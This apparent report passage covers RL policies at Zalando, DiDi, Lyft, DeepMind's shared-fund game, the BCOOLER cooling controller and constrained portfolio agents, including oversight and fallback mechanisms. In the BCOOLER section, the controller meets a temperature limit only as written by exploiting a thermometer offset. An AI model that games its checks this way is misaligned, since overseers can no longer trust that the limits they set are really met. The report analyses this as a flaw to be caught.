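| First experiment, worse-ranked half only | −65% | −60% | +237% (+178% to +295%) |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% (−29% to +4%) |
| Second experiment, worse-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (−9% to +30%) |
| Second experiment, better-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% (−54% to −11%) |

Blocking every override did not clearly change profit, because it removed valuable discounts along with harmful ones. Blocking only the managers' better-ranked discounts cut profit by about a third. The 237% gain from blocking the worse-ranked half is so large partly because some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices, which made the starting profit small. In the second experiment, the gain from blocking that half was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

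Both experiments were also short, so their results would not include later losses. Managers often discount a product to clear excess stock, and a retailer that sells 65% fewer units in two weeks may have to sell the rest more cheaply at the end of the season.

A more basic weakness is that the ranking relies on the same kind of forecast that the manager may be trying to correct. A good override can exceed the safety limits on Zalando's algorithm, such as a maximum weekly price change, and the forecast can show that it would be profitable. But if a manager has spotted a new fashion trend that is missing from the data, the ranking may put a good override near the bottom and block it.

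Developers can also design recommendations around what people are likely to do with them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that developers usually optimize predictions without modeling their effect on human decisions. At Alibaba's warehouses, Sun and colleagues tested a packing algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized experiment, workers switched boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages, down from 29.5%, and packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. This approach reduces departures caused by awkward instructions while still letting workers correct real mistakes.

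A firm can also require buyers to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Green cites experiments in which people who had to do this made better use of an algorithm. This would take too long for thousands of slow-moving products, but it could suit the few hundred that matter most. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override, and Green lists this as a measure that still needs evaluation.

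With any filter, a firm could let a small random share of the blocked overrides take effect. If these start to earn more than the algorithm's own decisions, the filter has begun to block useful knowledge.

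## Assigning work to drivers and sharing a common resource

A company's employees can dispute a policy's decisions when it orders stock, but when a policy divides work or money among people, they usually see only their own share and cannot override its decision. DiDi's dispatcher decides which drivers get which trips. In an experiment by Google DeepMind and several universities, a policy decided how much of a shared fund each of four players received.

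### How DiDi puts a value on a driver's location

The nearest driver is not always the best one to send. A trip to a quiet suburb leaves the driver in that suburb, where the next passenger may be a long way off. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a dispatcher that takes this into account. It keeps a table with one number for each small area of a city, an estimate of what a driver there will go on to earn. Every two seconds, it gives each possible pairing of a driver and a trip a weight:

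$$E_{ss'} = p_{ss'}\left[w_{\text{rew}}\, r_{ss'}^{*} + w_{\text{res}}\,(\gamma V_{s'} - V_s)^{*} - w_p\, f(ss')^{*}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the driver's location, $s'$ is the trip's destination and $p_{ss'}$ is the predicted chance that the trip goes ahead. The fare is $r$, the table's values are $V$, and $f$ is a penalty that the company chooses, such as the distance to the passenger. The three $w$ terms set how much each part counts. An asterisk marks a standardized number. To standardize a number, the program subtracts a running average, divides by a running standard deviation and maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can add dollars to kilometers. A conventional matching algorithm then finds the set of pairings with the highest total weight, using each driver and each trip at most once.

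Suppose one passenger wants a $10 trip, which is the average fare, and two drivers are free. Changes in location value average zero with a standard deviation of $4, and pickup distances average 2 km with a standard deviation of 1 km. The penalty weight is 0.2, and the example leaves out discounting.

| | Driver A, in a quiet area | Driver B, in a busy area |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the passenger | 3 km (0.73 standardized) | 1 km (0.27) |
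| Chance that the trip goes ahead | 80% | 90% |
| Value of current location | $12 | $24 |
| Value of destination | $20 | $20 |
| Change in location value | +$8 (0.88) | −$4 (0.27) |
| **Weight if only the fare and distance count** | 0.28 | **0.40** |
| **Weight if fare and location count equally** | **0.44** | 0.30 |

A dispatcher that ignores location sends B, who is closer. If it takes location into account, it sends A instead, because A gives up little by leaving and B will probably find another passenger soon.

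The table learns from the trips that the dispatcher assigns:

$$V_s \leftarrow V_s + \alpha\left[p\,(r + \gamma V_{s'}) + (1-p)\,\gamma V_s - V_s\right]$$

If A gets the trip, the bracket equals 0.8 × (10 + 20) + 0.2 × 12 = $26.40, minus the current $12 value of A's area. At a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01, that value rises to $12.14. DiDi makes this update before it knows whether the trip went ahead, because its systems could not report outcomes fast enough. Errors in the predicted probabilities therefore carry over into the table.

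The values start at zero, so they are unreliable early in the day. The best fare weights found in simulation fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.01 at the end in one city, and from 0.76 to 0.19 in another.

### Testing a policy on people who compete for the same trips

As with competing ad campaigns, a test that split a city's drivers between the old and new policies could count trips that one group took from the other as a gain. It could also understate a gain, because a policy that spreads drivers better across a city can benefit the comparison group too. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the same interference between groups at Lyft, a US competitor.

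DiDi therefore used a switchback test. For two weeks, five cities alternated every three hours between the new policy and the existing one, which considered only the current round of trips.

| City | Calls (millions) | Driver income | Trips completed, as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.5 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.1 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.0 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.5 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
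| VI | 0.2 | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Weighted average | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

The two largest cities account for 86% of the weighted average. If all five cities counted equally, the gain in income would be 0.58%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that the old rule already worked well in small cities, where drivers and passengers are sparse. The results table has no confidence intervals, so chance could also explain the poor results in those cities.

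Switchback tests also have a weakness, because each policy starts with drivers where the previous one left them. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after each change, so the engineers needed slots of more than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. If DiDi's cities adjusted as slowly, much of the data from each three-hour slot would reflect both policies, and the test would understate the difference between them.

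In late December 2021, DiDi made the new policy the main dispatcher in one large city. A comparison with 36 nearby cities that had kept the old rule put the improvement at about 5.3%. This figure can't be compared with the 1.34% because it measures an undisclosed mixture of results. It also comes from one city over a short period, and the researchers say a solid conclusion may have to wait.

### Why the companies chose simple value functions

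An earlier DiDi design used a deep network instead of a table of values. The network needed more information than the driver's location for each estimate, which was impractical given how often the dispatcher needs estimates. It also learned from historical data and did not adapt during the day, while DiDi updates the table every ten seconds. In simulations of three cities, the table raised driver income by 4.3%, 1.4% and 4.2% compared with a rule that minimized pickup distance. An improved version of the network raised it by 2.9%, 1.5% and 3.1%. The network did slightly better than the table in the second city, which had the most cancellations, perhaps because it had learned from past records where trips are less likely to be cancelled.

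Lyft also considered deep networks and rejected them as "not transparent enough" for such a critical system. Its value function adds up simpler values for map squares, times of day and types of vehicle, and updates them in real time. The weight of a pairing is the extra money the driver can expect from it:

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the chance of cancellation, $r$ is the expected fare and $d$ is the length of the trip. Suppose a trip has an expected fare of $18 and a 10% chance of cancellation, and takes a driver from a place worth $225 to one worth $215 after discounting. The trip's weight is then 18 − 0.9 × 10 = $9.

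Lyft ran switchback tests in all its cities in 2021 and then adopted the method everywhere. The share of requests for which it could not find a driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations by 3%. Lyft estimates the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, using its internal models. An early version left out some complications of the market and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

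The dispatch systems at DiDi and Lyft therefore use reinforcement learning, but the part that learns is not a deep neural network. This makes them easier to supervise, because staff can plot the values on a map and check whether a high value for a neighborhood makes sense, even though the values change all day.

### Newer dispatchers at DiDi

*RideGym* (2026), a paper on a standard simulator for ride-sharing, reports that many later methods inherited the approach of learning a value first and then matching. DiDi has since tried replacing both steps with a single neural network, described in *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The network takes in all the waiting drivers and trips in a round and builds the assignment one pair at a time. It is trained to imitate past pairings that ended in completed trips and to predict refusals and cancellations. Because this is ordinary supervised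 learning, DiDi moved away from reinforcement learning when it returned to deep networks.

In a two-week live test in three cities, which switched hourly between GenMatch and DiDi's existing system, GenMatch raised the completion rate by 3.9% and driver income by 3.0% compared with the existing system. In simulation, the 2022 table method had a completion rate 0.5% to 0.7% below that of the existing system, which has since overtaken it. In the one city used in both the simulations and the live test, GenMatch raised the completion rate by 1.2% in simulation and 5.4% live. Live gains are usually smaller than simulated ones, so it would be valuable to repeat the test.

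DiDi can delay offering a trip to a driver in case a better pairing appears. In *ALIGN-HOLD*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a new policy for this in five Brazilian cities over 28 days, switching policies every half hour. The new policy increased completed trips by 0.57% and driver income by 0.64%, with gains in every city, and DiDi now uses it throughout Brazil. Half-hour slots are short by Lyft's standard, but delaying a pairing probably has a quicker effect than moving drivers around a city.

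### Who sets the objective and who loses

DiDi sets the objectives of its dispatch systems. For the 2022 system, it chose the penalties and the measure, such as total driver income, that the search for weights maximized. In *EXHOLD*, Liu, Wan and Lu (2026) describe the company's first learned policy for holding pairings. Its reward counts a completed trip as +1 and deducts more when a passenger cancels than when a driver does, though a driver might have chosen different weights. They explain that bad passenger experiences are harder to model from past data and that they also set the weights with business impact in mind.

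ALIGN-HOLD replaces those hand-set weights with a reward learned from behavior. It is trained on comparisons between related pairings, in which one that led to a completed trip ranks above one that did not. Nobody asked passengers or drivers what they preferred, and a long, poorly paid trip counts as a success if it was completed. Measuring only completed trips can hide a loss to drivers, as live tests of two partial versions showed. Without one filtering step, the policy completed 0.17% more trips than the existing system but lowered driver income by 0.37%. Without a step that focused training on difficult comparisons, completed trips rose by 0.10% and income fell by 0.26%.

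Even total driver income can hide losses to individual drivers. If one driver's daily earnings rise from $100 to $130 and another's fall from $100 to $80, the total is up 5%. The table method creates a risk of such losses. Driver B in the example gives up a $10 fare because the average driver in that area soon finds another passenger. If B was about to go home, B loses the $10. Lyft's value function creates the same risk, since it averages over drivers who work all day and drivers who stop early.

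Passengers can also be worse off. In City VI, the share of requests that ended in a completed trip fell by 1.1%, while drivers earned slightly more. ALIGN-HOLD holds back pairings with long pickups, long waits or low past acceptance more often than its predecessor did, which may most disadvantage people in outlying areas. The changes are small, at most 0.28 percentage points for any group.

The published live results are averages for cities and times of day, so they do not show how the gains were spread among drivers. A switchback test would make this fairly easy to measure, because the same drivers work under both policies. A company could compare each driver's hourly income in the two sets of time slots and report how many drivers lost income, how much they lost, and in which areas.

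Drivers who object to a trip can decline or cancel it. But the dispatcher uses past behavior to predict whether a pairing will succeed, so drivers who turn down trips may just receive fewer offers. They are in a much weaker position than a retail buyer who has the right to change an order.

The European Union has given platform workers more formal rights. Member states have until December 2, 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). The directive promotes transparency, human oversight and accountability when algorithms manage platform work, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, the employment lawyers Parekh and Bell expect some countries to find the directive's stricter requirements for automated decisions challenging. The directive does not cover DiDi's drivers in Brazil.

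The dispatcher works too fast for anyone to approve each assignment, so oversight would have to focus on the weights, the effects on different groups of drivers, and individual complaints.

### A shared fund that can run out

A bad driver assignment wastes one trip, but a fishery or a loan fund can run out for good if people take too much from it. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, turned this problem into an online game with real payments.

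Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a manager offers each player $i$ an amount $e_i$. The player returns some of it, $c_i$, and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever the players return grows by 40%:

$$R_t = \min\left(200,\; R_{t-1} - \sum_i e_i + 1.4\sum_i c_i\right)$$

If the manager hands out the full 200 units, the four players must return 143 to refill the pool and can keep the other 57, or about 14 each, every round. A player who keeps everything earns more right away, but if all four do so, the pool is empty after one round and the game ends.

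The researchers compared the learned manager with three simple ones that always hand out the whole pool:

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

At $w = 1$, everyone gets an equal share, so players can benefit from others' contributions without returning anything. At $w = 0$, shares are proportional to what each player returned in the last round. A player who returns nothing then gets nothing in every later round, because they have nothing to return. The third manager used $w = 0.5$.

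The team first recorded 537 games between people and built neural networks that imitated the players. It then trained a policy on these virtual players, using the total amount that players kept as the reward. In the first experiment, 640 new participants played 40 rounds in 160 groups, with 40 groups assigned to each manager.

| Manager | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
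|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned policy | 65% | About 36% |

Players under the learned policy earned roughly 150% more in total than under the proportional manager, the best of the simple ones. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. But the policy was only slightly better than the mixed manager at keeping everyone in the game.

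### The rule behind the policy

Koster and colleagues found that the policy divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. It cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. When the researchers gave it false information about the pool's size, its offers changed in the same way, which is good evidence that it was responding to pool size rather than to something correlated with it.

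They wrote this pattern as a formula, letting the weight on equal shares depend on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The researchers chose the exponent by trying many values on the virtual players and keeping the one that earned the most, rather than reading it out of the network. The result is close to a switch, as the table shows for a group that returned 40, 30, 30 and 0 units in the last round.

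| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to the player who returned 40 | Offer to the player who returned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 67 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 69 | 4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 60 | 0.1 |

Contributors rebuild the pool first, and only then do excluded players get enough to take part again.

In a second experiment, with 40 groups for each manager, the formula and the learned policy earned about the same, and both beat the proportional manager. The formula also divided the money more equally than the other two. The team then retrained the policy on the additional data and tested it and the formula with 80 groups each. The new policy earned somewhat more, but the formula again divided the money more equally. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row, and the new policy's lead over the proportional manager grew with each game.

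Players rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand than the learned policy, and were more willing to play with it again. This may partly be due to the instructions, which told players under the formula how the manager would treat them when the pool was full or low, but told players under the learned policy only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players therefore preferred an explained rule to an unexplained one. The comparison is still realistic, because nobody could describe the network's behavior as precisely as the formula's.

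### What a laboratory game can show

The game has an advantage over the ride-hailing tests because each group had its own pool and could not affect the others. The researchers could therefore assign managers at random and attribute differences between groups to how each manager divided the pool. The results are good evidence that a permanent penalty can keep people from contributing again when they otherwise might, and that a short penalty can avoid this.

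These results are much weaker evidence about how to run a welfare program or a fishery. All the players were in the UK or the US, and the stakes were small: total pay averaged about £15 an hour. Everyone had the same opportunities, and the manager saw exactly what each person returned. In real life, someone may contribute nothing because of illness or a failed harvest. A player who got no offers for five rounds lost a few minutes' earnings, while a family that gets no support for five months could lose its home. The researchers also dropped about 10% of games because a player quit. If players were more likely to quit after the manager had excluded them, the remaining games make exclusion look less harmful than it was.

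Training would also be difficult to repeat outside the laboratory. The virtual players predicted real ones accurately because the team could record hundreds of complete games, including many in which the pool collapsed. A government could not collect similar data on fisheries without letting many of them collapse.

The researchers chose the objective, as DiDi did for its drivers. They rewarded total earnings, regardless of who received the money. The first policy still divided the money fairly equally, but the retrained one earned more than the formula and divided the money less equally. Someone who cared more about the poorest player could have trained a policy to maximize the lowest of the four incomes.

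The players could not talk to each other, vote or choose another manager. Their only way to protest was to keep everything they received, and the policy responded by cutting them off. In an earlier game, members of the same team had trained a policy to win players' votes, so it is technically possible to give the people affected a say in the objective. In this study, players gave their opinions in a questionnaire after the game, and they favored the rule that earned them slightly less but divided the earnings more equally.

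## Limits on actions and handing control back

The players who shared a fund could not switch off the policy that managed it, but building operators could switch off BCOOLER, DeepMind's controller for cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER's safeguards in full, whereas RBC and Alibaba have published very little about theirs.

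In a cooling plant, chillers cool the water that circulates through a building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but lets the chillers use less. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as the chillers' water temperatures and the flow through the pumps. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The existing system used hand-written rules from Trane, a supplier of building controls.

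### How the controller screens its actions

The controller had to respect 59 limits on the settings themselves, such as keeping a chiller's target temperature between 40°F and 52°F. A program can check these before it acts, so it can guarantee them. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water reaching the building. The controller had to predict those, and it did so in a loop:

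1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on settings.
2. For each combination, have ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each limited reading.
3. Discard every combination whose predicted readings, plus a margin for uncertainty, break a limit.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for uncertainty.
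5. If no combination remains, return control to Trane's rules.

The ten networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. They tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and disagree about rare ones, so the spread of their predictions sets the margin. If a reading $c$ has an upper limit $u$, action $a$ passes when

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

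Here $\mu_c(a)$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c(a)$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$, set at 1, determines how cautious the controller is. Among the actions that pass, the controller usually picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$, where $E$ is energy use.

Suppose the water reaching the building must not exceed 45°F, and the controller is comparing three actions.

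| Action | Predicted temperature | With margin | Predicted power | With margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8 ± 0.5°F | 45.3°F | 400 ± 10 kW | 410 kW | Discarded |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F | 420 ± 10 kW | 430 kW | Chosen |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.4°F | 44.4°F | 410 ± 30 kW | 440 kW | Allowed, but scores worse |

Action A would probably stay within the limit, but the networks' predictions for it differ too much. Action C has a lower predicted power use than B, but that prediction is less certain. With a limit of 44.3°F, all three would fail and Trane's rules would take over.

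In 5% of rounds, the controller instead explored only among actions that had passed the limits, favoring those whose energy use was uncertain but might be low. Unlike in JD.com's bidding system, disagreement between the networks could block an action in live use.

### Who could stop the controller

Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the controller's recommendations took effect. Control went back to the rules automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. DeepMind's team and the building-systems provider could each turn the controller off if its recommendations worried them, and Trane had to flip the switch again to restart it. The building's system also ran safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

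### What the live tests found

DeepMind tested the controller for three months at a university and three months at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. It used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. The researchers alternated the controller with Trane's rules each day, left out the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

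The baseline was fair because engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the test. The controller kept readings within their limits about as often as the rules did. However, it saved less in hot weather with high demand, and the tests took place between the hottest and coldest seasons, so midsummer savings could be smaller. Rawat counts the work as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. The tests were too short to try the system without individual safeguards, so nobody knows how much each one contributed.

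### Where the guarantee ends

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on readings hold only if the predictions are correct. Even if the networks' disagreement measured their error perfectly, a margin of one standard deviation would be modest. With normally distributed errors, an action exactly at the cutoff would break its limit 16% of the time.

The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. Trane's rules had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so early versions of the networks learned to predict from the weather and other conditions alone. Their average error was still low, but a network that ignores the settings predicts almost the same readings for every action, so the filter cannot separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

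The developers found this fault by changing one setting at a time, such as raising a chiller's target temperature by half a degree, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. They fixed it by giving the networks fewer, carefully chosen inputs and training them only on data from the controller's own operation, although Trane's rules had produced about ten times as much data.

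A limit on a sensor reading also depends on the sensor's accuracy. At one plant, the main thermometer's reading was not allowed to exceed 45°F, and a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. This saved energy and respected the limit as written. If the main thermometer had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm even though the recorded temperature met the limit.

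The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but chillers were not supposed to start or stop more than once every two hours, so some consequences of switching a chiller came too late to predict. The engineers therefore used a hand-written rule to decide how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the learned controller.

Too many limits also caused problems. Some combinations conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that were routine under Trane's rules. Engineers had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary, because facility managers had never needed to write them all down.

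### Limits on a portfolio

With portfolio agents, too, a program can check some limits before trading, such as a cap of 80% of a fund's holdings in shares, but has to predict whether the fund will stay within others, such as a cap on tomorrow's losses. The results below all come from backtests or simulations.

Researchers usually write the task as a *constrained decision problem*. The policy maximizes its return while keeping the average of a second quantity, the cost $C$, within a budget $d$:

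$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t C_t\right] \le d$$

The cost $C$ could be 1 on a day when the portfolio breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. A common method subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward and raises $\lambda$ during training as long as the average cost exceeds the budget. Enkhsaikhan and Jo use a version of this method in *Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization (Student Abstract)* and report no violations in testing.

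Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, object that a limit on average cost lets a policy offset violations with high returns. A client's mandate does not allow this, because a breach still counts in a profitable quarter. A limit on the average also does not control when violations happen, so a policy that may break the rules on 5% of days could do so on 12 days in a row during a crash.

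In one study, researchers trained a PPO policy to divide money among ten funds holding shares, bonds and commodities under six rules that changed with the market. At least 40% had to be in shares in a rising market, but at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio could comply throughout. During training, their method tried eight random variations of each proposed portfolio, estimated the probability that the policy's choice would satisfy all six rules, and adjusted the policy to raise that probability. They trained the policy on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested it on data from 2021 to 2026.

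| Training method | Days on which the portfolio broke a rule |
|---|---|
| Return only | 96–98% |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% |
| Estimated probability of compliance | 4.8% |

The improvement is large, but 4.8% is still about 12 days a year. Like Alibaba's stock target, this training makes bad actions less likely but doesn't block them. The audit also depended on a statistical model that labeled the market each day as rising, falling or in crisis. If the model mistook a crisis for a rising market, a portfolio full of shares would have counted as compliant.

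### Repairing a forbidden allocation

All six rules concern only the portfolio's weights, so a fund could check every proposal and correct the ones that fail. Yıldız and colleagues left this step out to measure what the policy itself had learned. *MARS* (2025) includes such a step, using fixed rules to bring every trade within the limits.

*Action repair* replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. A common method picks the closest permitted portfolio:

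$$w^{\text{repaired}} = \arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_i \left(w_i - w_i^{\text{proposed}}\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of portfolios that satisfy the rules. Suppose no asset may exceed 35%, and a policy proposes 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for four assets. The repair cuts the first to 35% and gives 5 points to each of the others, for a final portfolio of 35%, 35%, 20% and 10%. Sharing out the excess in proportion to the other weights would have raised the second asset to 39%, which is also forbidden. Das and colleagues use a repair of this general type to keep each of their ten share indices between 3% and 35%.

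Repairing proposals can interfere with training. If every proposal above 35% becomes 35%, lowering a proposal from 50% to 49% doesn't change the result, so the policy gets no signal to correct itself. The same problem left DDPG running a single copy of the web service. Yıldız and colleagues encountered a similar problem when converting the network's outputs into weights, and had to adjust the training calculation so that the policy could move away from single-asset portfolios. A fund should also record how often it repairs proposals, because a policy that needs constant correction may have learned very little.

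Repairing an action to meet a limit on outcomes also requires predicting those outcomes. *MORTAR* (2024), which is designed for physical systems, uses a model to predict whether an action is unsafe and then an optimizer to search for a safe replacement. This search may find an action missing from a fixed list of candidates like BCOOLER's, but both approaches depend equally on a model's predictions.

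### Limiting the average of the worst losses

For limits on losses, many researchers use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). It builds on *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that a portfolio stays at or below with probability $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of losses. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) gives the general definition for a loss $L$:

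$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1}\text{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

Suppose a fund simulates 100 equally likely outcomes for each of two portfolios and sorts the losses from smallest to largest.

| Portfolio | 95th loss (VaR) | Five worst losses | Average of the five (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3% | 4%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 12% | 7% |
| Y | 3% | 3.5%, 3.5%, 4%, 4%, 5% | 4% |

A limit on VaR would treat the portfolios as equally risky, while a CVaR limit of 5% would reject X. There is also a formula that avoids sorting the losses, which *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

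$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \min_{v}\left\{v + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(L-v)^+\right]\right\}$$

For portfolio X, the minimum occurs at $v = 3$. The five worst losses exceed 3% by a total of 20 points, or an average of 0.2 points across all 100 outcomes, so CVaR is 3 + 0.2/0.05 = 7%. A training program can adjust $v$ and the policy together.

Developers can limit CVaR or penalize it in the reward. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) maximizes the return while keeping CVaR below a fixed value. The vine copula study subtracts a multiple of each period's CVaR from its reward. With a penalty, a high enough return can offset any risk. Penalizing each period separately also does not limit the total loss. A fund that loses 2% a day for ten days is down 18%, even if no single day looks extreme.

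Das and colleagues report that their PPO policy reduced the risk of large losses under market stress, but their CVaR figures for the COVID period show the opposite.

| Period | CVaR, equal weights | CVaR, PPO | Annual return, equal weights | Annual return, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 15.1% | 19.6% |
| 2020–2021 | 0.414 | 0.460 | 23.4% | 33.3% |
| 2022–2023 | 0.303 | 0.294 | 7.1% | 13.6% |

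The policy took more tail risk in the most dangerous period and earned a higher return for it. Its reward function allowed this because the risk limit had to hold in only 65% of simulated scenarios, and an extra 10 percentage points of return canceled the penalty for falling 10 points short of that target. The paper describes no separate test period, so the policy may do worse on new data.

Any CVaR estimate also uses very few observations. The worst 5% of a year's daily returns covers about 13 days, and if none of them was a crash, the estimate does not reflect crash losses.

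### Abstaining when predictions prove unreliable

BCOOLER's filter relies on its predictions being good enough to use. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli, 2026) instead describes a controller that relies on predictions only once they have proved reliable. The controller can divide money among three portfolios. *Safe* ignores the predictions and trades little, *Follow* shifts some money toward the shares that the predictions favor, and *Reverse* shifts some away from them.

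Every position lasts five trading days, and the controller then compares its result with Safe's. Follow or Reverse may receive money only if its record passes a test over its last 50 completed results:

$$\bar{x} - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} > 0$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average gain over Safe, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of results. If Follow has gained 0.10% on average with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the left side is −0.016%, and the controller abstains. An average of 0.15% would pass. The test is less strict than it looks, because the five-day periods overlap and 50 results contain less information than 50 independent ones.

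Two further safeguards do not depend on that record. For each open position, the controller reserves enough of a loss budget to cover the worst result assumed possible, and it cannot open new positions once the budget runs out. It also keeps 80% of the starting money in Safe permanently, so the fund's value cannot fall below 80% of what Safe alone would have been worth.

In a backtest on 82 shares from 2017 to 2025, the controller abstained completely on 62% of decisions. At worst, the fund was 0.159% behind Safe. The controller did not make the predictions profitable. In an earlier test with rules fixed in advance, acting on the predictions in reverse earned 0.43% a year less than holding equal amounts of each share. The researchers designed the controller after seeing that result and label its backtest exploratory.

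The value of the test is less clear. The worst shortfall was 0.268% with neither the test nor the loss budget, and 0.106% with the budget alone, which was better than with both. In simulated markets, where the researchers could choose how informative the predictions were, the controller abstained on 98% of decisions when the predictions were useless and on about a third when they were informative. This is good evidence that the test can distinguish informative predictions from useless ones, at least in a simple market.

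The predictions came from a linear regression, not deep reinforcement learning. The test uses only completed results, so a fund could apply it to a neural policy, but this study does not show how well that would work.

### Why handing back is harder in a market

When BCOOLER hands back control, Trane's rules can adjust the pumps and chillers within minutes. A fund that stops its policy, even with the kill function that regulators require, still holds the policy's open positions and can keep losing money on them.

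Selling can make the losses worse. Suppose a fund owns a million shares priced at $10, and every 100,000 it sells lowers the price by 10 cents. If it sells half at once, the price falls steadily to $9.50 and the fund receives an average of $9.75. It loses $125,000 on the shares it sold, and the shares it kept are worth $250,000 less. The fund may recover the second loss if the price rises again, but not the first. If the fund has borrowed against its shares, the lower price could force it to sell more. Other funds with similar stopping rules might also be selling.

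The fallback can lose money too. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues stress that Safe is a portfolio of shares, not cash. In the same backtest, a standalone version of Safe fell 37% from its peak. Their guarantee limits the extra losses from trusting predictions but does not protect the fund from a falling market. The guarantee also assumes that no position does more than about 5% worse than Safe over its five days.

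Their loss budget does suit a market in one important respect, because it sets aside money for a loss before the fund takes the position, when declining still costs little. Abstaining affects only new positions. Existing ones run to the end of their five days, which avoids a sudden sale but leaves the fund exposed until then. The backtest assumed that trading costs 0.05% of the value traded and does not move prices, so it cannot show what a large fund would pay to move back to Safe.

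Before a fund starts using a policy, it needs a plan for its open positions in case the policy is stopped. The plan should state which holdings to keep, how fast to sell the others and who can change that pace. It should also cover the restart, because a fund that repeatedly leaves and re-enters the market pays trading costs each time. BCOOLER's engineers handled a similar problem by limiting how often a chiller could switch on and off. A fund could set a minimum waiting period and require a person to approve the restart, although it might then miss part of a recovery.
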